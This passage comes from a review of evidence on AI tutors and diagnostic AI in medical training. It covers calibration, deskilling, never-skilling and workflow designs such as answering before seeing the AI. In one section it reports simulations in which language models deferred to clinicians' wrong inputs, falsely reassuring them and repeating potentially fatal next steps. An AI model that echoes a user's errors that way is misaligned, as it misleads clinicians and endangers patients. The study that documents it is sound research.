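The group with both kinds of tutor matters most for the claim about AI-only learners, but Shah and colleagues only compare AI tutors with human tutors. In their totals, they count the 28 students who had both as "control" participants, together with students from other trials who had no tutor.

An earlier McGill trial had the opposite result. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), students averaged 0.14 with an AI tutor and −0.62 with an expert, according to the review by Shah and colleagues. The review combined the two trials, but their results were so inconsistent that the average meant little. A second meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, found a small advantage for AI tutoring when human experts rated the students' technique, but rated the certainty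 of that evidence as low.

These trials test hand skills, and there is reason to expect diagnosis to be different. A simulator records exactly where an instrument is and how it moves, so the AI tutor can detect a mistake even if the student is unaware of it. A chatbot that suggests the wrong disease has no such record to check its answer against. If it could detect the error, it would presumably have suggested another disease. To catch this kind of mistake, the student needs a separate source of information, such as a supervisor who recognizes the disease or a later test result.

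*Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding AI feedback to a teacher's. In the study, 50 interns in Shenzhen wrote admission records at the start and end of a hospital rotation. All of them received feedback from teachers, and half also received a report from the LLM DeepSeek V3 with scores and suggested improvements. After adjustment for their first record and the complexity of the case, the interns with both kinds of feedback scored 11.15 out of 20 at the end, compared with 9.09 for those with teacher feedback alone, but the benefit appeared only in simple cases.

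The result is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek also marked the final records, so interns who had seen its reports may have learned what scores well. The average score of all 50 interns fell during the rotation, from about 10.6 to 10.1. The groups therefore differed at least partly because the interns with only a teacher got worse, which is hard to attribute to the AI.

Teachers and AI can also disagree. In *Virtual patients and standardized patients combined training*, some students who practised on simulated patients became confused or less confident when the AI's score did not match the teacher's. The study reports this as a drawback, but it might help overconfident students by giving them a reason to look at the case again. A drop in confidence helps only when the student's answer was wrong, though, and the study did not report whether the answers students doubted were wrong.

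The table shows which of the four groups in a full test each study included.

| Study | Neither | Human alone | AI alone | AI and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staal and colleagues | yes | prepared corrections | no | no |
| Teng and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kämmer and colleagues (protocol) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Çiçek and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Randombage and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |
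| McGill trial of 2025, in Shah and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hu and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes |

Only the Sri Lankan study and the later McGill trial compared learners helped by an AI alone with learners helped by both an AI and a person. In the Sri Lankan study, Randombage and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy. Shah and colleagues list performance, emotions and mental effort as the outcomes of the McGill trial. The studies that did measure confidence against accuracy had no group helped by both an AI and a person, so nobody has directly tested the central part of the claim, that human feedback prevents AI users from becoming overconfident.

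### Correction without a teacher

If learners mainly need to know when they are wrong, software might be able to provide that feedback. *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* compared 61 students who received AI feedback after practising with a robot "patient" with 54 who practised without feedback. In a later practical exam marked out of 10, the students who received feedback averaged 7.39 and the others averaged 6.68.

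Most of that gain came from taking a general medical history. On diagnosis and management, which together counted for one point, the averages of 0.59 and 0.52 were not significantly different. The students were also at different hospital sites, so better teaching at one site could explain part of the gain. Still, software can easily check whether a student asked about allergies, because the conversation shows it, but it is much less able to check a diagnosis that it might get wrong itself.

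A small trial of diagnostic training had a more encouraging result for AI. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes 12 radiology residents who learned to classify breast ultrasound images by studying alone, with diagnostic software, or face to face with an expert. After training, those who studied alone averaged 38 points, compared with 52 for those who used the software and 54 for those taught by an expert.

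With about four residents in each group, the small gap between software and expert is weak evidence of a real difference. The 14-point gap between software and studying alone is harder to dismiss. It counts against the strong version of the claim, that learners with only AI do worse than learners with no help. In a trial that Bihorac describes among students in China, those whose AI asked questions and withheld the answers later did better on a hard case than those whose AI supplied the answers, which also fits a more hopeful view.

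Learners could also receive feedback before they use an AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices first judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous across 100 trials, learning the right answer after each one. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally judged 120 new cells without AI or feedback. Their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score in this last phase, which gave them an incentive to state their confidence honestly.

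The AI's predictions came in three versions. One gave poorly calibrated probabilities that were often too cautious, another gave well-calibrated probabilities that were often close to certain, and the third named only the type of cell. The main finding was that practice with the miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration. The experiment can't show whether the early feedback was necessary for this, because every participant received it. It may have helped, since people who already know how often they are wrong may be better prepared to use an AI's uncertainty estimates. A further group that went straight to the AI would have tested this and resembled AI-only learners much more closely.

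### A year of supervised practice

All these studies are short, and some benefits of a good supervisor may take months to appear. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through 12 months of hospital rotations. Senior clinicians supervised the students as they used AI tools that interpreted scans or gave advice based on patients' records. The students completed surveys at the start, after six months and at the end about how much they took part in AI-assisted diagnosis, how well they understood AI ("AI literacy") and how critically they thought about medical questions.

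Students who took part more tended to improve in both AI literacy and critical thinking. The data were consistent with the explanation that using the AI helps students understand it, and that this understanding makes them think more critically. This seems to contradict the trial by Teng and colleagues, in which correct AI explanations did not help students and misleading ones harmed them considerably.

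The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* offers a second explanation besides supervision, which is how students use the AI. The students on rotations worked actively through real cases, while those in the trial read a finished explanation and chose an answer. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a supervisor who asks students to defend a diagnosis also makes them work more actively.

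The editorial argues that supervision is not enough on its own because "the benefits" accounted for only 38% of the total association between AI use, AI literacy and critical thinking. This figure is most likely the share of the association mediated by AI literacy. It can't be the share due to supervision, because every student in the study was supervised. The editorial also states that the benefits were weaker for students who lacked performance-oriented goals, meaning the wish to get good marks or look competent. But the abstract by Yang and colleagues reports weaker effects among performance-oriented students and stronger ones among those who wanted to master the subject.

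The study by Yang and colleagues can't show that supervision caused the gains, mainly because it had no unsupervised group. They compared students who used the AI a lot with students who used it less, and all of them were supervised. Unsupervised students might have gained less, or just as much.

Even the effect of using the AI is uncertain. To study it, Yang and colleagues used cross-lagged panel models, which test whether one thing predicts a later change in another. In simplified form, the model is

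later thinking = *a* × earlier thinking + *b* × earlier AI use + error

A positive *b* means that students who used the AI more ended up with higher critical thinking scores than their earlier scores would predict. The model also tests whether critical thinkers later use the AI more. This is better than a single survey, which can't show which came first, but *b* can be positive even if using the AI has no effect.

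Suppose curious students both use the AI more and think more critically, and that curiosity never changes. Each survey score is the student's curiosity plus random error, and the error varies as much between students as curiosity does. If both have a variance of 1, every score has a variance of 2 and every pair of scores has a covariance of 1. The best-fitting values of *a* and *b* then satisfy

2*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 2*b* = 1

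so both equal 1/3. AI use seems to improve later thinking, although in this example it does nothing. The earlier thinking score is an imperfect measure of curiosity, and AI use predicts later thinking only because it is a second measure of the same trait.

An enthusiastic supervisor could create the same illusion by letting students use the AI more often and also teaching them better. If Yang and colleagues had randomly assigned some students to use the AI more, the curious students and the good supervisors would have been spread roughly evenly between the groups.

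Another problem, perhaps the most serious for the question of overconfidence, is that the students rated their own critical thinking. If a year with an AI had made them think more highly of their reasoning without improving it, the survey would have recorded a gain, just as it would have if their reasoning had improved.

The two studies may be compatible, because Teng and colleagues marked students' diagnoses, while Yang and colleagues recorded students' opinions of how well they think. The same student could report better critical thinking after a year with an AI and still choose the wrong disease when a misleading explanation supports it. Researchers could test whether supervised students do better by giving them cases with some wrong AI advice at the start and end of the year and asking how sure they are of each answer. They could then compare the results with those of students who use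 the AI without supervision and take the same test.

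## When AI help improves diagnosis, and what remains without it

The best evidence against the claim that AI is generally harmful comes from trials that scored students' diagnoses and found large gains with AI. Some studies also tested what learners could do when they no longer had the AI.

### Large gains in rheumatology

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students at Marburg University in Germany diagnosed three written cases. The correct diagnoses were granulomatosis with polyangiitis (inflammation of the blood vessels), rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. Half the students could use books and websites but no LLM. The other half first answered under the same rules, then consulted ChatGPT-4o and answered again.

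Students with the LLM named the right disease in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group. They averaged 12.3 points and the control group 6.7 on a score that gave partial credit for plausible diagnoses. They also spent longer on each case, 505 seconds compared with 287, but they had to enter it into the chatbot and answer it a second time.

The 45-point gap overstates what the LLM added. The published confidence figures imply that the LLM group was already correct about 46% of the time before using the LLM, well above the control group. The table treats the 0-to-10 confidence scale as a percentage.

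| Students | Right diagnoses | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 32% | 61% | +28 |
| LLM group, before using it | about 46% | 52% | +6 |
| LLM group, after using it | 78% | 70% | −7 |

In the LLM group, accuracy rose by about 31 points and confidence by 18, so confidence went from 6 points above accuracy to 7 points below it. The control group was much more overconfident. The researchers call the LLM group's shift towards underconfidence "mis-skilling", which seems harsh, since the gap between confidence and accuracy was about the same size as before and each student answered only three cases.

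However, students may have become worse at discrimination, or telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Before using the LLM, they were more often right when they felt surer. Afterwards, their confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (the coefficient fell from 0.46 to 0.03). The later coefficient had a 95% confidence interval of −0.61 to 0.70 in the before-and-after comparison, so the link may not have weakened at all, although a second analysis gave a narrower interval of −0.26 to 0.31. If the link did weaken, these students were well calibrated on average but could not tell which of their answers to check.

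In the rheumatoid arthritis case, the patient was a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms for four months. ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before age 16. Only one of the 34 students in the LLM group had chosen that diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT, but 13 chose it afterwards, and the share of correct answers fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Two students asked ChatGPT about the age limit and kept their correct diagnosis.

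The trial's finding that students did better than the model alone also depends on the arthritis case. Across all three cases, the students were right 79 times out of 102 and the model 73 times. By the published percentages, the students were right 18 times out of 34 on the arthritis case and the model 6 times. On the other two cases together, the students were right 61 times out of 68 and the model 67 times. The students did better overall because many of them already knew the answer to the arthritis case, which the model usually got wrong. They would have done even better on that case without the model.

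The trial also made the LLM easy to use well. Students received a ready-made prompt, and the researchers had them repeat it if they left out any details of the case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by contrast, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Students who enter only some of the symptoms into a chatbot on a busy ward may gain much less than those in Marburg did.

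### The lung-cancer experiments

The Marburg students took no unaided test afterwards, so their scores can't show whether they learned anything. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured learning and performance separately in two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. The participants were master's students in medical sciences who had never learned to read scans.

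In the first experiment, 336 students heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then attended a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. They then practised on 30 chest scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether students saw an AI system's output in the workshop, during practice, in both or in neither. The AI marked the suspicious spot, listed its features and gave a probability of cancer. By itself, it was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%).

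In the table, precision is the share of cancer diagnoses that were correct, and recall is the share of cancers that students found. Both columns show the percentage-point difference from students who never had the AI.

| AI in training | AI in practice | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68% | – | – |
| no | yes | 75% | +15 | −9 |
| yes | no | 71% | +5 | −5 |
| yes | yes | 81% | +16 | +5 |

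Students who had the AI in both training and practice came close to the AI's own accuracy. They rejected its correct advice 16% of the time, compared with 23% for students who had it only in practice, but the two groups rejected its wrong advice about equally often (65% and 67%). Training with the AI therefore seems to have made students more willing to follow correct advice without making them noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice.

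Comparing the two groups that practised without AI shows what students had learned. Those who had trained with AI were right 71% of the time, and those who had trained without it were right 68% of the time. This small gain came from fewer false alarms. The students trained with AI also missed more cancers, by about 5 percentage points, although that difference was only marginally significant.

The second experiment found a much larger effect. None of its 240 students had the AI for the last 15 scans. Students who had never had it got 78% of these scans right, those who had seen only its marks and probabilities during the workshop got 82%, and those who had used the full AI on the first 15 scans got 88%. This last group also found more of the cancers, by 10 percentage points.

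This is strong evidence that beginners can learn from an AI, at least in the short term. But the control group had no answers to learn from when diagnosing its first 15 scans, while the AI supplied answers that were mostly right. The AI may have worked as an answer key, much as the researchers' prepared corrections did for the Dutch interns who practised on X-rays. A group that received the confirmed diagnosis after each of the first 15 scans would have shown whether the AI taught better than ordinary feedback. The students were also tested immediately, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. A human instructor had taught all of them, so they had not learned from AI alone.

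### Why the confidence scores don't settle the matter

He and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. They added the rating to the student's score if the diagnosis was right and subtracted it if it was wrong. In the first experiment, this confidence-weighted score was 60 points higher for students who had the AI only in practice, 21 points higher for those who had it only in training, and 82 points higher for those who had it in both.

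The researchers say the score captures calibration, but it can reward overconfidence. Suppose a student gets 75% of the 30 scans right. With a confidence of 5 on every answer, the student scores

30 × 5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 75

If the student reports a confidence of 10 on every answer, including the wrong ones, they score 150. Anyone who is right more than half the time, and whose confidence is the same on every scan, gets the best score by always claiming to be certain.

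The scores show that confidence changed. Students who practiced with the AI got about 2.3 more scans right than students who practiced without it. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds at most 20 points, so the extra right answers account for at most 46 of the 60 points. The rest must have come from changes in confidence ratings. Students may have become surer of everything, or surer only when they were right, and these possibilities have opposite implications for the claim about AI-only learners.

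In the second experiment, students who had used the AI scored 23 points higher on the scans they diagnosed without it. They got about 1.5 more scans right out of 15. That would explain the whole difference if their confidence ratings were around 8, so those ratings may not have changed.

### Do students trained with AI make the same errors?

Hospitals often ask for a second opinion on a suspicious scan, but this helps only if the second doctor doesn't make the same mistake as the first. If a whole class learns from the same AI, the students might all miss the same cancers.

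For each error a student made, He and colleagues counted how many others in the same group made it too. The average was 47 for students who never had the AI, 26 for those who had it only in practice and 21 for those who had it throughout. Some drop is expected, because fewer students make any given error when accuracy is higher. If errors were independent, the average would still have dropped from about 27 to 16 as accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The observed drop was larger, so students who practised with the AI seem to have made more varied errors.

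The result for students who had the AI only in training is less clear. They shared slightly fewer errors by this count, but the researchers also simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. If errors were independent, committees of students with this group's accuracy would be right about 80% of the time. The simulated committees were right 73% of the time, a shortfall of 7 points, compared with 6 points for students who had never had the AI. This one-point difference is small, but it does not support the idea that training with AI makes errors more varied.

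In the second experiment, the committees of students who had used the AI on the first 15 scans fell short by 3 points, compared with 5 for the control group. Practising with an AI therefore does not necessarily lead people to make the same mistakes as each other after they stop using it. But all these students used it for less than a day, and students who learned from the same system for years might pick up more of its tendencies.

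### Dental students who became faster but no better

A trial in Saudi Arabia found no such learning. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 dental students on how deeply decay between teeth had spread. Four weeks after a first test, the students attended a one-hour session with the same teacher and the same 20 X-rays. One group saw each X-ray both with and without coloured marks from an AI program, and the other saw only the plain X-rays. All took a second test without AI the next day.

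The AI group's average score fell from 30.0 to 27.7 out of 60, and the other group's fell from 28.8 to 27.4. The true difference on the second test could plausibly have been as large as about 5 points in either group's favour, so the trial rules out a large effect of the AI but not a modest one.

In the study by Alkattan and colleagues, students who trained with AI finished the second test 4.4 minutes faster than the first, and those who trained without it finished 4.0 minutes faster. The difference between those figures was far from significant (p = 0.81), and both groups may have sped up because they were more familiar with the test. Alkattan and colleagues conclude that training with AI made the students more efficient because the AI group finished the second test three minutes sooner than the other group, but the AI group had also finished the first test 2.6 minutes sooner, before any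 training.

The students in this trial also had little chance to learn from the AI. They had already completed their radiology courses, and an hour of extra teaching improved neither group. More importantly, the program outlined suspected decay but did not grade its depth, which was the skill tested. The lung-cancer students were complete beginners, and their AI gave a probability for the exact question they had to answer.

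The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education* describes an earlier Danish trial with a similar result. The trial randomly assigned 74 dental students to look for early decay with or without AI, and the groups did not differ significantly in a later session without AI. Neither dental trial suggests that brief AI use damages students' unaided skill.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

If people can learn from an AI's right answers, they can presumably learn from its wrong ones too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether each sample was diseased, which depended only on whether it had more dark or light cells. They were university students and adults recruited online, and they needed no medical knowledge.

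The third experiment, with 243 people, gives the clearest comparison because one group never had AI advice. The other groups received AI advice on 60 samples. The advice was right on 50 but wrong on all 10 samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. Everyone then judged 25 more samples without AI. The table shows how often people misjudged the 60/40 samples.

| Group | First 60 samples | Later samples, without AI |
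|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |

After the AI was removed, people who had received no warning made four times as many of these errors as people who had never used it. The task was easy, and they could see for themselves which colour was more common. A student learning from an AI what a rare disease looks like can't check it so easily, so the AI's mistakes might be harder to unlearn. But students also have other teachers and textbooks, while the participants had only the AI and a short practice round.

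The warning was that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Vicente and Matute conclude that it protected people's later judgments, because the unwarned group differed significantly from those who never had AI and the warned group did not. This reasoning is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Their other two experiments support the conclusion. In the second, people who received a similar warning made errors on about 14% of the critical samples after the AI was gone, compared with 28% for people who received no warning, and the effect over the whole experiment was significant. In the first, people who knew that 20% of the advice was wrong later had an error rate of 7%, compared with 13% for people who knew that 80% was correct and 19% for those who knew neither. These differences in the later phase were not significant on their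 own, but they were in the same direction in all three experiments. A warning probably reduces carried-over errors but does not eliminate them.

People already had a good idea of how often the AI failed, so the warnings seem to have worked by making them more careful. In the first experiment, people told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22% of its advice was wrong, when the true figure was 17%. Both informed groups' estimates were further off. Yet the uninformed group, who knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but not which answers were wrong, copied the most errors while it was on.

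### Deskilling: the Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling means losing a skill through disuse, and never-skilling means failing to acquire it. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI to mark possible growths. The AI was then on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without the AI. The fall was statistically significant, including after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

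The study was observational, though, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on January 1, 2022. This gave the centres room for more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons for an examination. The number of these examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. People who came off the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons other than age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

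The results with AI give some support to these rival explanations. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they ever used it. A loss of skill could explain this if the AI made up for only half of the loss. But a change in the patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues also point out that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which regression to the mean would also cause.

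Even if the AI caused the fall, these doctors probably did not forget how to recognize an adenoma. They had 28 years of experience on average and had used the AI for three months at most. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when an AI was marking growths for them. A loss of motivation and focus would be closer to automation complacency than to a lost skill, and a doctor might recover from it quickly.

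### Later studies without a loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used a similar AI. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies.

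| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped using it, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse at finding polyps than before, in a comparison that adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients. The odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 1.03 times the original odds for inexperienced doctors and 0.93 times for experienced ones. The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.70, which is outside the Norwegian confidence intervals for both groups.

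This counts against a loss as large as the Polish one, but the two studies measured different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so the adenomas that doctors missed may have been mostly small. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it might have missed the same effect.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline either. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without the AI, while weaker ones stayed at the same level. The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

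The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) interprets the same data less favourably. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without the AI than with it, and the letter suggests that the AI distracts them with trivial growths. But the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without the AI, so distraction would have had to make doctors miss over half of all cancers, which is hard to believe. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so those examined without the AI may have been sicker despite the matching.

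*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of lost skill and kept only the Polish one, which it classes as a signal that needs confirmation. The study's researchers call it "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to letters about it. The evidence from colonoscopy therefore doesn't establish that AI causes deskilling. It also concerns finding growths on a screen, and a doctor's ability to reason from symptoms to a disease might fade faster or more slowly.

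### Never-skilling

For students, never-skilling is the more serious worry. An experienced doctor who has grown careless still knows what an adenoma looks like, but a student who has always relied on the AI's marks may never have learned. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for those marks won't learn to search as systematically as the best doctors do.

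Failure to learn is also harder to detect than deskilling, which shows up as a decline in the same person's performance. A student who isn't learning has no earlier, better performance to compare with. Their scores may even rise, but more slowly than they would have without AI, so researchers need a comparison group that learns without it.

The seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they began. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations before the AI and those after it. They were not significantly better afterwards, although doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI could have held the doctors back, or they may already have reached a plateau. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had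 no comparison group of similar doctors who trained for the same period without the AI.

The lung-cancer and dental experiments did have comparison groups, and the results of their unaided tests mostly count against never-skilling. Students who had used AI scored about the same as the others or higher. The main exception was the first lung-cancer experiment, in which students who had trained with AI missed more cancers. But students in these experiments used AI for a few hours at most, and never-skilling would result from years of skipping the work of forming their own hypotheses. The lung-cancer students also still did some of that work, because they had to weigh the AI's probability against what they saw on the scan. They would have much less of it to do with a chatbot that names the disease and explains it.

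### Calculators and autopilots

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots, which raised similar fears. They argue that people who hand a task to a reliable tool practise it less and turn their attention to other work, a shift they call "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI looks for growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths it finds. If patients do better as a result, losing some skill in spotting growths may be worth accepting.

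Diagnostic AI is only partly comparable to a calculator. An accountant who has forgotten long division loses very little, because a calculator almost never gives a wrong sum. Doctors are supposed to catch a diagnostic AI's mistakes, but the AI makes it unnecessary to practise the knowledge they need to do so. Autopilot is a closer comparison, because pilots have to take over when it fails. That comparison is also less reassuring, since the Polish researchers' reply cites evidence that heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

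Van de Sande and colleagues largely accept this. They say reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without AI. Their argument fits experienced doctors better than students, who don't yet have the skill they would be reallocating.

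## Changing the tool and the order of work

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which keeps a skill in use but gives up the AI's help during practice. A milder approach is to keep the AI and change what it shows or when. Most of the designs researchers have tested are meant to make users check the AI's advice before accepting it.

### Answering before seeing the AI

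The simplest change is to have users write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez favour this "reasoning-first" order for trainees, but present it as a concept, not a tested method.

Writing down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may help because early advice can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people move too little. A student who sees "pneumonia" before reading the case may look for signs of pneumonia and never think of a blood clot in the lungs. If the student has already written "blood clot", they can compare the two answers, and the disagreement is a reason to reread the case. The risk is that people defend what they have written and reject good advice.

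Interest in the order of work grew partly out of the disappointing GPT-4 trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians scored little better on written cases with the model than without it, and well below the model's score on its own.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more structured way of working would help. They gave 70 physicians, 39 of them residents, the same cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticized both. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other first answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, then showed the AI their answers and could revise them.

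Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it after answering on their own scored 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first, so neither order had a clear advantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant but a secondary result.

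Physicians who saw the AI second scored 75% on their first answers, using conventional resources alone. Their 7-point gain after seeing the AI may come partly from looking at the cases again. Answering before seeing the AI took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions.

The trial was a weak test of protection against wrong advice because the AI alone scored 87%, so there was little wrong advice to resist. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this protection directly, but with 240 trainee teachers instead of medical students. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as right only if both were right. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading, and nobody told the trainees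 which.

| Result | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right answers with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Mean confidence with misleading advice | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| Overconfidence gap with misleading advice | +17.0 | +32.0 |

The confidence figures in the table follow from the published accuracy and gaps. Answering first nearly halved overconfidence because people were right more often, while their confidence stayed about the same. Discrimination, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, was also similar, at about 13 points for those who answered first and 12 points for the others. Answering first therefore protected people from bad advice without making them much better at recognizing their own mistakes.

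In a test without AI two weeks later, those who had answered first got 47% right and the others 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The benefit of answering first depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the raw percentages, answering first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by 1.0 point when the advice was good, so it would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right less than about 94% of the time. The loss with good advice is uncertain, however, and Yan's adjusted estimate implies a loss of about 4.5 points, which would lower the break-even point to about 78%. The accuracy of the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues was probably between these two figures, which may be why the order made so little difference there.

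Writing down an answer doesn't seem to stop people from changing it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists in hormone disorders diagnosed difficult cases, then reviewed an AI's answers. When their first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the AI's, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, although the AI's first choice was right in only 57% of cases.

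Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, an experiment with written scenarios, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed a judgment before seeing the AI's output.

### Keeping the first answer from the AI

Users who answer first and then show their answer to the AI can bias its analysis. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list from this step contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any physician's answers. The sample was small, with 29 cases from each group, but the difference is large.

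*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulations with 61 published cases and eight models, some at several reasoning settings. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal.

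If the AI sees a student's wrong answer, it can agree and falsely reassure the student. Students can avoid this by recording their answer where the AI can't see it and giving the AI only the case. They can share the answer afterwards to get comments on it. If the AI must see the answer from the start, it helps to tell the AI how uncertain the answer is. In the simulations, misleading notes made three newer models less accurate. Explicit statements of uncertainty restored the lost accuracy while keeping the benefit of good notes.

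### Showing the AI's confidence

Without a confidence score, an AI's suggestion looks the same whether the AI is nearly certain or almost guessing. Showing its confidence as a percentage should help users decide where to focus their effort, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong. But in the X-ray study by Rainey and colleagues, the AI was nearly certain of a wrong answer.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested the effect of showing users how confident the AI was. In the study, 28 health professionals, mostly radiologists, judged whether breast ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. The participants completed five rounds of ten images, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with percentages and other details added.

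When the AI's confidence was below 90%, participants trusted its suggestions less, agreed with them less often and took longer to decide. Designers would want roughly this response, but it did not measurably improve participants' accuracy. The abstract describes a substantial rise in trust when the AI was highly confident, but the results show only a small rise that could be due to chance.

The finding that high AI confidence lowered accuracy is also doubtful. The published table gives a significant fall of 1.5 points with high confidence and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low confidence. Rezaeian and colleagues may have swapped these two estimates. Swapping them back would make them about equally precise, as they are for the other outcomes, and would mean that accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the AI was highly confident.

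The paper attributes the fall in accuracy to over-reliance. But participants were right about 74% of the time when they saw suggestions without percentages, and the AI's overall accuracy was 81%. Following it more often should have helped them, unless it did unusually badly on the images where it was most confident. Everyone also completed the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or harder images could have lowered accuracy. Stress rose significantly in the round that added the tumour's suspected location.

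The experiment measured participants' trust in the AI but not their confidence in their own diagnoses, so it can't show whether displaying the AI's uncertainty makes people less overconfident.

### Withholding doubtful advice

If showing users a low confidence percentage doesn't make them careful enough, the tool can hide its low-confidence answers and leave those decisions to them. Researchers call this selective prediction. It should prevent commission errors in those cases, since users can't follow advice they don't see.

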